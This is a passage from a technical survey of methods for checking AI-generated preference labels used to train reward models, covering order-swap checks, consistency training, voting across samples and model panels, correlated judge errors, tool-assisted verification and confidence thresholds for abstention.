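The gains run from 5 to 9 points. They don't come from correcting mistakes, because the check discards pairs, and a pair that passes keeps the label the first query alone would have given it. The average can rise because the discarded answers were worse than the rest, or because the policy trained on checked labels later produced pairs that were easier to judge.

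The discard rates make it possible to separate these two effects. The earlier formula for the accuracy of a single answer becomes (1 − *d*)*a* + *d*/2, where the discard rate *d* replaces the swap-flip rate and *a* is the accuracy on the kept pairs. This assumes that the labeller contradicted itself on every discarded pair. For Button Press, the formula gives 0.633 × 0.723 + 0.1835, or 64.1%, compared with 63.06% in the unchecked runs. Averaged over the four tasks, it gives 62.2%, compared with 62.6% for the unchecked runs and 69.2% for the checked labels. Before any pairs were discarded, the labeller seems to have been no more accurate in the checked runs than in the unchecked ones, so selection could account for nearly all of the gain.

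An earlier pair of figures for the same task is roughly consistent with this. Without imagined movements in the training data, the check raised average accuracy on Button Press from 58.2% to 64.8%. Selection alone would produce that rise at a discard rate of about 45%. Tu and colleagues don't give the discard rate for this version, but 45% isn't far above the rates they do report.

All this assumes that the accuracy figures cover only the kept pairs, which the paper does not state outright. It says that the researchers extracted all sampled pairs from training and compared the labeller's judgements with the scripted teacher's. Two details suggest that only kept pairs were counted. The method gives a discarded pair no label, so there would be nothing to score. The paper also notes that the labels for one variant without the check were not self-checked, which would hardly be worth mentioning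 if checking did not affect which labels counted. If the figures did cover every pair, the labeller's accuracy on the kept Button Press pairs would have to be about 85%, and the whole improvement would come from the policy producing easier pairs. Even then, the check would not have corrected any labels.

Ties also affect the result, since GPT-4o-mini could reply 0 for a tie, while the scripted teacher always picks a winner. If a fifth of the answers about discarded pairs were ties, the calculated figure for Button Press would fall from 64.1% to 60.4% with ties counted as errors, or rise to 65.2% with ties left out of the accuracy. In both cases, selection would explain most of the 9-point gain.

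The calculation can't show whether the kept pairs were easier. Even if all the pairs were equally hard, two noisy answers would agree on some and disagree on others, and the ones that agreed would be right more often because two matching answers are stronger evidence than one. The *Guardian* experiment gives some reason to doubt that difficulty is the main factor, because the summaries on which judges flipped were hardly more alike than the rest.

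### What a checked label is worth

The check makes the labels more accurate, but it discards some pairs and costs more because it asks about each pair twice. Halving the errors may or may not justify losing a third of the pairs. That depends partly on how much a wrong label harms Bradley-Terry training.

Suppose the reference prefers option A with probability *p*, and the labeller reports the reference's choice with probability *a* and the opposite choice otherwise, at random. The share of labels that favour A is

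$$q = a\,p + (1-a)(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2} + (2a-1)\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

The labeller's errors multiply the lean's distance from 50% by 2*a* − 1. If the labeller is right 72.3% of the time, a pair on which the reference leans 60% to 40% gets labels that lean 54.5% to 45.5%. The reward model then learns too small a gap between the options, because the cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model's predicted probability equals *q*. It still ranks the options correctly if *a* is above one half and it has enough labels to detect the lean.

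How many is enough? The share of *n* labels that favour A varies by chance with a standard error of about 1/(2√*n*) when the pair is close. Errors in the labels make the lean smaller but leave this chance variation about the same. To see a lean that is 2*a* − 1 times as large just as clearly, the reward model needs 1/(2*a* − 1)² times as many labels. So a label with accuracy *a* is worth roughly

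$$(2a-1)^2$$

of a perfect one. At 63.06% accuracy that is 0.068, so it takes about 15 such labels to replace one perfect label. At 72.3% it is 0.199, and 5 labels will do.

A checked pair is worth this value multiplied by the chance that the pair is kept. A checked query is worth half as much, because each pair takes two queries. The table gives these values in units of one perfect label, using the accuracies and discard rates of RL-SaLLM-F.

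| Task | Unchecked, one query per pair | Checked, per pair | Checked, per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button Press | 0.068 | 0.126 | 0.063 |
| Door Open | 0.041 | 0.057 | 0.029 |
| Door Unlock | 0.106 | 0.124 | 0.062 |
| Handle Pull | 0.050 | 0.079 | 0.039 |

On every task, asking again with the options swapped gives more benefit per pair but less per query than asking once. The check is therefore worth using when pairs are scarcer than queries.

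If selection explains the whole gain, a check with discard rate *d* multiplies the value of a pair by 1/(1 − *d*) and the value of a query by half of that, so it breaks even per query when *d* is 50%. The discard rate was below this in RL-SaLLM-F (34–38%) and just above it for DeepSeek-V3.1, which flipped on 53% of the *Guardian* pairs when the article came first.

In a simulator, the program can draw as many pairs as it likes from the policy's stored attempts. By this estimate, 4,000 labelling queries on Button Press would have produced either 4,000 unchecked pairs, equivalent to about 273 perfect labels, or 2,000 checked pairs, equivalent to about 252. The case for checking is stronger when pairs are limited or slow to produce, as with a fixed collection of texts or a physical robot that takes minutes to produce each movement.

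In RL-SaLLM-F, the check doubles the number of labelling queries, but Tu and colleagues found that it raised the cost of a training run only from about $1.75 to $2.19. The program requests an imagined movement only after a pair has passed the check, so each failure saves a relatively expensive query. As a result, the reward model also has over a third fewer imagined movements to learn from, which the table doesn't show.

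The estimate assumes that errors are random and equally likely on every pair, and that an unchecked program shuffles the order of the options. It applies best to close pairs. On pairs where the reference is 95% sure, errors do more damage, and with the Button Press figures the check would roughly break even per query. Above all, the formula doesn't cover systematic errors, such as a preference for length, which more labels can't average out.

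### Training the judge to be consistent

Another way to lose fewer pairs is to train the labeller to contradict itself less. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this at Meta in *J1*, using Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. The labeller reasons in writing before it gives a verdict, and reinforcement learning rewards correct verdicts. This requires pairs in which the better answer is known, and the team constructed 22,000 of them.

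They trained the small judge in three ways. One version was trained on each pair in a single random order. Another was trained on both orders in the same batch and rewarded for each correct verdict. The third was rewarded only if it was right in both orders. The table gives the results on PPE Correctness, a benchmark of about 12,700 pairs of answers to questions with checkable solutions. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures, and "wrong in both" is the remainder, so it may include a few replies without a usable verdict.

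| 8-billion-parameter judge | Accuracy, average of the two orders | Right in both orders | Flipped | Wrong in both | Accuracy on pairs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.4% | 30.2% | 44.1% | 25.7% | 54% |
| Single random order | 58.0% | 38.3% | 36.7% | 25.0% | 61% |
| Both orders | 58.8% | 39.1% | 36.8% | 24.1% | 62% |
| Reward only if right in both | 58.3% | 43.9% | 28.7% | 27.4% | 62% |

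The consistency reward reduced flips from 36.8% to 28.7% of pairs, but the judge didn't become more accurate. On about 5% of all pairs, it went from flipping to being right in both orders, and on about 3% it went from flipping to being wrong in both. Anyone using this judge with a swap check would keep more pairs at the same accuracy as before, but the check would miss a few more errors. A low flip rate is therefore a poor guide to a judge's accuracy once its developers have trained for it.

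On JudgeBench, a harder benchmark, the reward raised the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders from 42.0% to 45.4%, and cut the share of verdicts that flipped with the order only from 27.7% to 26.0%. That looks more like a real improvement, although the gain in correct judgements is just 12 of 350 pairs.

Showing the judge both orders made almost no difference to flips on PPE Correctness compared with a single random order, so shuffling may be enough, at least as a first step. Xu and colleagues randomly shuffled the two answers while training the Rubric-ARM judge, and report that this greatly reduced position bias.

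A swap check needs a labeller with some ability to judge the pairs, because agreement between two bad answers means very little. In the table, the judge flipped on 44% of pairs before training, and its accuracy on the rest was hardly better than its accuracy overall. The 70-billion-parameter judge, trained on both orders, flipped on 21.9%, and the check would raise its accuracy from 72.6% to about 78%.

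Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a pointwise judge, which scores each answer alone, so the order of the answers cannot bias it. It can still give both answers the same score. The small pointwise judge did so on 9.4% of PPE Correctness pairs and ranked 53.8% correctly, which the researchers present as better than the share of pairs that the pairwise judges got right in both orders. That comparison is a little unfair to the pairwise judges, because they get no credit when their verdict flips with the order, even though one of the two verdicts was right. If ties and flips both get half credit, the pointwise judge scores 58.5% and the pairwise judges score between 58% and 59%. At this size and on this benchmark, scoring answers separately replaced contradictory verdicts with ties and wrong rankings, but did not make the judge better at telling which answer was correct.

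### Estimating the order effect

*DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) leaves the labeller as it is, measures how strongly position affects its choices, and subtracts that effect. It uses much the same model as *BayesJudge*. The log-odds of choosing option A over option B are the gap between their scores, plus an order effect *b* if A comes first or minus *b* if A comes second. DIAL fits a separate *b* for each judge, then adjusts the corrected scores using a limited number of human comparisons, since a judge without position bias can still disagree with people.

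In this model, averaging the two orders distorts the gaps between options. Take a judge with *b* = 3 and three options, A, B and C, where A is 2 ahead of B and B is 2 ahead of C, so A is 4 ahead of C. For a gap of 2, the judge chooses the better option 99.3% of the time when it comes first and 26.9% when it comes second. The average is 63.1%, which corresponds to a gap of 0.54 in a Bradley-Terry model. For the gap of 4, the same steps give 1.86. But if A is 0.54 ahead of B and B is 0.54 ahead of C, then A should be 1.07 ahead of C, so no set of scores can reproduce all three averages. Cai and colleagues show that this inconsistency arises whenever *b* is not zero. The average still favours the better option, but it shrinks small gaps by a larger proportion than large ones.

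A program with access to the labeller's probabilities could avoid this by averaging the log-odds instead, because the two order terms then cancel, as they do in *BayesJudge*.

Discarding also distorts the distances, but in the opposite direction. If the two answers are independent, the odds that a surviving label favours A are the odds in one order multiplied by the odds in the other. The order terms cancel again, but the gap doubles. An option that is 1 ahead on its merits should win 73% of the time, but it wins 88% of the surviving labels, whatever the size of *b*. The size of *b* does change how many pairs survive. With no order effect, 61% of such pairs pass the check, and with *b* = 3, 13% do.

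DIAL can separate the order effect *b* from the scores without seeing every pair in both orders, as long as the comparisons connect all the options and include at least one suitable loop. A single pair shown in both orders is such a loop. So is a triangle of A against B, B against C and C against A, with each pair shown only once per query in a fixed order. If the judge picks A over B, B over C and C over A, and the first-named option came first each time, the scores cancel around the loop, leaving only the order effect to explain the result. In practice, estimating *b* well takes many comparisons.

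To test the method, Cai and colleagues collected over 410,000 judgements from 21 language models, in both orders, on three benchmarks where people had also compared the answers. For five order-sensitive judges, they then skewed the data so that only 5% of comparisons appeared in the swapped order. A method that pooled all the judgements and ignored order predicted human choices markedly worse. Adding eight artificial judges that chose only by position made its predictions worse still, while the versions of DIAL that account for order stayed stable.

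These experiments ranked between 5 and 20 chatbots, each compared many times. A preference dataset for training usually contains thousands of texts that each appear in only one pair or a few, so most texts are not part of any loop. A developer could still estimate *b* on a sample of pairs shown in both orders and add it as a constant to the reward model's loss for the rest. This would take little more than one query per pair. Cai and colleagues did not try this method, which would depend on the order effect being the same size for every pair. Their model makes that assumption, and they list richer models of position and ties as future work.

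## Asking many times and asking several models

A swap check compares two answers from one labeller. Developers can also collect more answers, from the same model or from several, and take the majority answer. The argument for this dates from 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if voters decide independently and each is right more often than not, the majority becomes more accurate as voters are added, approaching certainty. If independent labellers are each right on 70% of pairs, the majority of three is right on 78%, the majority of nine on 90% and the majority of 25 on 98%.

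Votes are independent if one labeller's mistake on a pair doesn't make the next labeller any more likely to make it. Misleading pairs, where the worse option looks better, break this condition. Suppose three quarters of the pairs are ordinary and the rest are misleading, and each labeller is right 90% of the time on ordinary pairs and 10% of the time on misleading ones. Each labeller is then right 70% of the time overall. A majority vote of nine labellers gets nearly all of the ordinary pairs right and nearly all of the misleading ones wrong, so it scores about 75%, as would a majority vote of a thousand.

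A formula from survey statistics, due to Leslie Kish, expresses this loss as a number of votes. Let φ be the average correlation between two labellers' errors, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err on the same pairs. Correlation multiplies the variance of the average of *k* votes by 1 + (*k* − 1)φ, so the *k* votes are only as informative as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\varphi}$$

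independent ones. However many labellers vote, this number stays below 1/φ. In the example above φ is 0.57, so nine labellers are worth 1.6 votes.

| Labellers | φ = 0 | φ = 0.2 | φ = 0.39 | φ = 0.57 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 9 | 9 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 1.7 |

The formula describes how noisy the average vote is. The majority vote's accuracy also depends on how accurate each voter is and which pairs they get wrong, so the formula alone doesn't give it.

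### Sampling one model repeatedly

The easiest panel to assemble is one model asked several times. In self-consistency, the model writes several pieces of reasoning, with some randomness in its choice of words, and a program averages the answers or takes a vote.

Lee and colleagues tried this on their summarisation task. With one piece of reasoning, written at temperature zero, the labeller agreed with human choices 78.0% of the time. When they averaged the soft labels from 16 pieces of reasoning per pair, agreement fell to 76.2% at a temperature of 0.3 and kept falling as the temperature rose, to 72.8% at 1.0. Four samples gave results within 0.4 points of those from 16. The team also showed every pair in both orders, so 16 samples required 32 rounds of labelling per pair.

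The experiment changed both the temperature and the number of samples. It did not include a run with one sample at temperature 1.0, which would have separated the two effects. If that run would have scored 72%, averaging achieved almost nothing, but if it would have scored 66%, averaging recovered more than half of the accuracy lost to randomness. The researchers suspect that a higher temperature produces worse reasoning, but they found no common pattern when they read examples.

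In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran the missing comparison on a related task, in which three open models judged whether a summary was factually consistent with its article. The figures are balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on consistent summaries and its accuracy on inconsistent ones.

| Judge | No random sampling | One sampled run, average | Majority of three sampled runs |
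|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58.4% | 59.1% | 61.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 69.3% | 69.8% | 72.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.2% | 79.4% | 80.6% |

Sampling did no harm here, and the vote added 1.2 to 2.5 points. The drop in Lee and colleagues' experiment therefore probably came from the temperature rather than the averaging, although the models and tasks differ. The gain from voting is still modest for three times as many queries.

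Voting can help only when answers vary. Haldar and Hockenmaier also had the models compare chatbot conversations, with ties allowed, and Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. Newer models' answers seem to vary less. The 2026 paper *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* tested five judges on finding the step at which an AI agent's work went wrong, three times for each of 20 failures. The two GPT-6 judges named the same step all three times in 15 and 19 of the 20 cases, while the older GPT-5.5 and o3 did so in fewer than half.

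The same happens when models answer questions instead of judging. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), GPT-5 answered 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test five times each. Voting corrected 18 of its first answers and made no correct ones wrong, but on the questions it still missed, it usually gave the same wrong answer all five times. A small 7-billion-parameter model, tested on 77 questions, gave five identical answers only 22% of the time. Voting corrected ten of its answers and made seven correct ones wrong.

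When there are three possible answers, such as A, B and tie, a vote can settle on a wrong answer that the model gives less than half of the time. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) proves that this happens if the wrong answer is the model's most frequent one.

### Using all of the probabilities

A program doesn't need to sample the label in the final step, because the model's probabilities for the possible answers already give the proportions that repeating that step many times would approach.

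*TrustJudge* (2025) gives an example in which a judge scoring an answer from 1 to 5 assigns a probability of 62% to a 3 and 38% to a 4. The most likely score is 3, but the mean is 3.38. If the judge assigned another answer a probability of 95% for a 3 and 5% for a 4, the two answers would tie on most likely score, but the first would have the higher mean, since the second's would be 3.05.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the two methods using four judges and two benchmarks. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. On RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one is known to be better, GPT-4o scored each answer separately from 1 to 9 without writing any reasoning. Taking the mean raised its accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0%. The accuracy of the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B rose from 72.2% to 79.3%.

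Ties explain nearly all of both gains. GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs, and each tie counted as half correct. On those pairs the mean picked the better answer 72% of the time, which accounts for 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or 3.7 of the 4 points. The same calculation for Llama gives 6.7 of the 7.1 points. When GPT-4o chose directly between two answers, the mean raised accuracy much less, from 89.7% to 90.5%.

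Written reasoning reduces the benefit because it narrows the distribution. On RewardBench, GPT-4o's scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, had a standard deviation of 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model commits to one line of argument, so its final probabilities no longer reflect its initial uncertainty. For Llama, the accuracy of the mean was 79.3% without reasoning and 72.7% with it. However, reasoning usually helped the smaller models when they chose directly between two answers, and Lee and colleagues found that it consistently improved PaLM 2's labels. A soft label read after one piece of reasoning probably still overstates the labeller's confidence, and averaging over several pieces would be one way to correct for that.

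### A panel of nine models

Different models have different training data and developers, so they might make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.

The main test used natural language inference, in which a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and their most common answer served as the reference. Kohli drew 1,000 items from each of three of these datasets (one a variant with only two options) and another 1,000 from RewardBench, which uses the same task as preference labelling. For each dataset, Kohli also simulated a panel whose members had the same individual error rates but voted independently.

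| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel | Best single judge | Simulated independent panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel did as well as its best member, Qwen3-32B, on MNLI and worse on the other three. Out of 1,000 preference pairs, the panel mislabelled 73 and its best member mislabelled 45. The panel made more errors because the weaker judges sometimes outvoted the best one when it was right.

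All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the MNLI items, when independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such item. Some items are hard for everyone, but this explained only 7% of the shortfall in Kohli's simulation, which measured difficulty by disagreement among the human annotators (13.5% with a finer measure). Even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth 2.67 votes. Ten human annotators were worth an estimated 5.8 votes on the full dataset.

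When all nine judges gave the same MNLI answer, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% when at least one dissented. Unanimity is therefore informative, but less so than if the judges were independent, because nine independent judges of this quality would almost never agree on a wrong answer. This matters if a developer uses the share of votes as a soft label, since a nine-to-nil vote then becomes a hard label. If unanimous preference labels were also right only 91% of the time, the gap between the two responses' scores should be about 2.3.

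Kohli tried several ways to improve the panel. Rewording the prompt, listing the possible answers in reverse and raising the temperature hardly affected the number of effective votes, and having the judges write out their reasoning lowered it to 1.94. Weighting each judge by its accuracy raised the panel's MNLI score by 0.2 points and left its RewardBench score unchanged. Dropping Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors overlapped heavily with those of Claude and GPT-4o, raised the MNLI score by 1.3 points.

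Choosing judges from different companies doesn't reliably prevent shared errors either. In each of the three pairs of judges with the most similar errors, the two judges came from different companies. Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.60. A panel of the best judge from each family had fewer effective votes (1.93) than the full panel of nine judges.

### How models come to share errors

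Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for the same pattern in many more models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, covering 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same developer shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even those with different developers and architectures. Replacing every model on a panel with a more accurate one may therefore improve the labels but make voting less useful.

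Language models can make the same errors as a judge with a different design. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested this with Jev, a model that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. They took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven datasets of human ratings, 84 in all, and checked how three language models had rated the same texts. Of the 252 ratings, 242 repeated Jev's error. The researchers expected about half, based on how often the models gave those answers elsewhere. When they repeated the test with the errors of a second model of Jev's type, 218 of the 252 ratings matched.

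Some of Jev's 84 mistakes may be reasonable answers to texts that people also disagree about. Several people had rated the texts behind 72 of the mistakes, and they disagreed on 62 of those, so the models' answers could be matching some of the raters' rather than the recorded label. The sample also consists of Jev's most confident errors, where overlap is likely to be highest. Over all of Jev's errors, the language models repeated its answer 19 to 34 percentage points more often than expected on six datasets and 9 points more often on the seventh, which is still a lot of overlap. Combining the judges' ratings never clearly improved on the most accurate judge.

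### When pooling helps

The best single judge is a demanding standard, because a developer needs reference labels to identify it. Kohli's nine judges had an average accuracy of 67.5% on MNLI, so the panel gained 4.5 points over a judge picked at random. Kohli uses the difference between the best and the average judge to reconcile these results with those of Verga and colleagues, whose 2024 paper popularised panels of language models and compared them with the average judge. A panel protects a developer from choosing a bad labeller, but if a few hundred reference labels are available, using them to find the best labeller may be more useful.

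More elaborate pooling can sometimes beat the best judge. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) combines the judges' full score distributions and varies each judge's weight from one example to the next. Across 16 test settings, this raised the average rank correlation by 0.039 over the strongest single judge, and it improved the correlation in 12 of them. The best pooling method depended on the task and the judges, so a developer would have to compare methods on labelled data first.

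Panels can also make verdicts more consistent. Feng and colleagues measured how often a judge's verdict on a pair changed when the order of the two responses was swapped. On difficult pairs, the rate was 24.5% for a panel of three strong models and 25.0% for its most consistent member. On easy pairs, a panel of three weaker models had one of the larger improvements, with a rate of 11.6% against 13.3% for its most consistent member. Having copies of a model debate the verdict was usually worse than asking the model once. With Qwen3-4B, debate raised the rate on easy pairs from 12.9% to 33.4%.

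*PrefCLM*, a 2024 method for training robots, pools scores from several language-model agents whenever the learning algorithm needs a preference between two movements. The agents may use different scales, so a program first normalises their scores. It then combines them using Dempster-Shafer theory, which allows part of an agent's belief to stay unassigned instead of being divided between the options.

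Suppose one agent puts 0.6 of its belief on movement A, 0.1 on movement B and leaves 0.3 open, while a second puts 0.5 on A, 0.2 on B and leaves 0.3 open. Dempster's rule multiplies the beliefs together, discards the combinations that contradict each other and rescales the rest. The support for A is

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.5}{1 - (0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.5)} = \frac{0.63}{0.83} \approx 0.76$$

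which is more than either agent gave it. That is reasonable if the agents provide independent evidence. But if the second agent is an exact copy of the first, the rule raises the support for A from 0.60 to 0.82, although the copy has added no information. Agents built on similar language models fall somewhere between these cases, so the combined preference is likely to be too confident.

### Agreement and accuracy

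Developers often have no reference labels, so they report how often their labels stay the same when other models repeat the labelling. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) did this in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* for 1,220 pairs of answers to questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. GPT-OSS-120B first assessed each answer separately, and a fixed rule turned the assessments into preferences. When three other models repeated the assessments, 1,119 of the preferences (91.7%) stayed the same and only 15 reversed. The other 86 presumably became ties.

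Most of these pairs were easy, however, which raised the overall rate of agreement. In 957 of them, the preference depended only on whether an answer attempted a reply or declined for lack of evidence, and 99.8% of those preferences survived. By subtraction, only about 62% of the other 263 did. Those preferences depended on whether an answer was correct, complete or faithful to the legal sources, which is where a second opinion was most needed.

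Even on hard cases, agreement would not prove the labels right, because models can make the same mistake. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) measured how often this happens on financial exam questions, which have known answers. GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each answered several versions of every question, for example with the options reordered or the wording changed, and the researchers scored how consistent the answers were. Of the 2,014 wrong answers, 60% were highly consistent, and in most of those cases the model gave the same wrong answer every time. The two models also shared 3.5 times as many consistent errors as would be expected if their mistakes were independent.

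Consistency was still a useful signal. About 34% of the inconsistent answers were wrong, compared with 6% of the consistent ones. Keeping only the consistent answers would have lowered the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8% and removed a tenth of the data. Most errors would still have passed the filter because nearly 90% of all answers were consistent. The more reliable a model is, the larger the share of its remaining errors that will be consistent, as its correct answers usually are.

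Among the 13 models that Feng and colleagues tested, the more consistent ones also tended to make fewer errors, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Consistency can help a developer choose a labeller, but *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) warns that reliability statistics may not rank judges by accuracy, because errors that occur together can raise the score.

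## Checking with a different question, abstaining and handing over

When a labeller makes the same mistake every time and other models share it, repeating the question or asking a panel of models will not reveal it. A check can catch such a mistake only if it adds something the first query lacked, such as a closer look at each option, a known answer, a search result or some human labels. Some of these checks correct the label, and others only show that the developer should not use it.

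### Describing each option before comparing them

In SPEAR, Wu and colleagues have a vision-language model compare images of a robot at work. They split the question into parts:

1. The labeller analyses the first image alone.
2. It analyses the second image alone.
3. It compares the two analyses in writing and picks the image that shows more progress.
4. If the evidence is too thin, it declines, and the program leaves the pair out of the reward model's training data.

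The separate analyses are meant to address the position bias and mixed-up image features described earlier. Wu and colleagues report that, with this prompt, the robot learned tasks it failed to learn with the old one. But they introduced the separate analyses, the written comparison and the encouragement to be cautious together, so we can't tell from this result which of them mattered.

Splitting the question gives the labeller no new information about the images. If it fails to detect that the gripper has slipped off the handle, its description will leave that out, and the comparison will be based on the same error.

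### Different procedures for different tasks

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *HRLAIF*, found that the quality of ChatGPT's preference labels for Chinese and English responses depended heavily on the type of task. Their basic procedure already showed ChatGPT every pair of responses in both orders and had it reason before scoring. Its labels agreed with people's on 78% of open questions but only 48% of multiple-choice questions, where it tended to reward detail and style over correctness.

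For mathematics and multiple-choice questions, they replaced the general question with narrower ones:

1. ChatGPT extracts the final answer from each response and checks it against the known answer.
2. A program ranks every correct response above every wrong one.
3. ChatGPT compares the correct responses with one another, looking at each step of the reasoning.
4. Two wrong responses receive a tie, which has no effect on the reward model's training.

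| Task | Agreement with people, basic procedure | Agreement with people, HRLAIF |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 48.1% | 82.2% |
| Mathematics | 55.6% | 80.0% |
| Open questions | 78.1% | Same procedure |
| Reasoning, reading comprehension, summaries | 56.6% | Same procedure |
| All | 58.6% | 68.4% |

These figures leave out ties. The basic procedure had to rank many pairs of wrong responses, while HRLAIF set such pairs aside, so part of its gain probably comes from skipping hard pairs. The rest comes from the known answers, which people have to supply for every question.

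After training on the basic labels, people preferred the policy's responses to those of the original model 58.1% of the time, but the share of responses they found satisfactory fell from 62.9% to 58.3%. The policy had learned to write more detailed answers, and some of the added detail was false. With the HRLAIF labels, people preferred the trained policy's responses 56.9% of the time, and the satisfactory share rose from the original model's 62.9% to 65.0%, a gain of only five of the 240 test prompts. Automatic tests gave clearer evidence. After 360 training steps, the average score on four benchmarks had dropped from 47.3 to 39.4 with the basic labels and had not changed with HRLAIF.

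Better labels did not always make a better policy. The share of satisfactory answers to multiple-choice questions rose from 60% to 75%, but in mathematics it stayed at 25%, even though the labels improved by 24 points. Li and colleagues suggest that accurate labels protect a policy's existing abilities more than they add new ones.

### Searching the web and running code

Most questions from users come without a known answer. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) gives the labeller tools to gather evidence. A language model first decides whether a response would benefit from fact-checking, running code or checking arithmetic. The fact-checking tool splits the response into single claims, rewrites each so that it makes sense alone, and searches the web for support. The code tool runs the program and can write extra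 tests. The system then gives the labeller both responses and all the findings. If no tool seems useful, the system uses the ordinary labeller instead.

The researchers added these tools to several existing labellers, including one that uses a simple prompt to pick the better of two texts and another, ArenaHard, that writes its own answer before comparing the two texts.

| Pairs | Labeller | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with tools |
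|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual texts | GPT-4o, simple prompt | 63% | 81% |
| Long factual texts | GPT-4o, ArenaHard prompt | 78% | 80% |
| Competition programming | GPT-3.5-Turbo, simple prompt | 31% | 71% |
| Competition programming | GPT-4o, ArenaHard prompt | 38% | 72% |

On the factual texts, the longer prompt gave most of the improvement that tools could bring. Asking the labeller to answer the question itself already checks its label with a different question, and this needs no search engine.

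The programming results show a kind of error that repeated queries would probably miss. Without tools, the labellers chose the correct program only 26% to 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Every correct program came from the original dataset and every wrong one from GPT-4, and the labellers seem to have been biased towards GPT-4's style. Reversing the order of the programs would not remove that bias, and a panel of similar models could share it, but running the programs did expose the errors.

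Tools were less useful elsewhere. On 116 mathematics problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve, accuracy with tools stayed around 56%. ArenaHard, without tools, did better on these problems, but the system with tools was more accurate on another mathematics benchmark. On simple programming tasks, where GPT-4-class labellers alone were over 97% accurate, tools lowered accuracy by up to 9 points, possibly because running the code introduced new errors. On chat and safety questions, the system usually fell back on the ordinary labeller and lost less than 2 points of accuracy.

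Findeis and colleagues also read 30 of the system's failures. In nine, the system had picked the wrong tool, for example checking facts when the better response was a refusal on safety grounds. In 18, the labeller was wrong both with and without the tools. The labeller still has to interpret the evidence, so it can misread a search result or give too much weight to a true but irrelevant statement.

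### Judging the judgment

Another option is to ask a model whether a verdict is sound. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a paper from Meta, used one model to write answers, judge them and compare its own judgments, then trained it on the results both to answer and to judge. A second review can catch a verdict that contradicts the reasoning given for it or doesn't follow the instructions. But a model that reviews its own verdict without new evidence will tend to approve an error that comes from a false belief.

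Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, use statistics to assess the verdict of a panel. Their method, SCUR, predicts how each judge should respond to a pair from the responses of the other judges. It then looks for three warning signs:

- the predicted preference is close to even;
- the judges are unsure, or differ from what the other judges' responses predict;
- the verdict is sensitive to changes such as swapping the answers or using a stricter rubric.

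Each sign becomes a percentile between 0 and 1, and the risk score is

$$\text{risk} = 1 - \big[(1-z_1)(1-z_2)(1-z_3)\big]^{1/3}$$

Percentiles of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5 give a score of 0.71, while their plain average is 0.63. One strong warning therefore raises the score more than it would raise an average.

On pairs from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between chatbot answers, a panel of 17 judges was wrong 34.3% of the time. Among the half of the pairs with the lowest risk scores, the error rate was 19.5%. Simpler measures of uncertainty did nearly as well, the best giving 22.2%. Ba and colleagues can rank verdicts by risk without human labels, but a developer needs labels to tell what error rate a given cut-off will produce.

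### Declining below a threshold

A developer with some human labels can set the cut-off by measurement. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, do this in four steps:

1. They estimate the labeller's confidence by showing it a few examples of human preferences before the pair. They repeat this with different sets of examples, typically five, and average the probabilities. If the verdict depends on which examples the labeller has just read, the average moves towards 50%.
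2. They collect several hundred pairs with human labels, usually 500, and look for a confidence threshold. Starting from a very strict one, they lower it gradually and count how often the labeller disagrees with people on the pairs it keeps.
3. At each threshold, they calculate an upper bound on the true rate of disagreement. They stop lowering the threshold when the bound reaches the limit they have chosen.
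4. New pairs above the threshold get a label. The rest go to a stronger model with its own threshold, and if the strongest model is not confident enough either, the system abstains.

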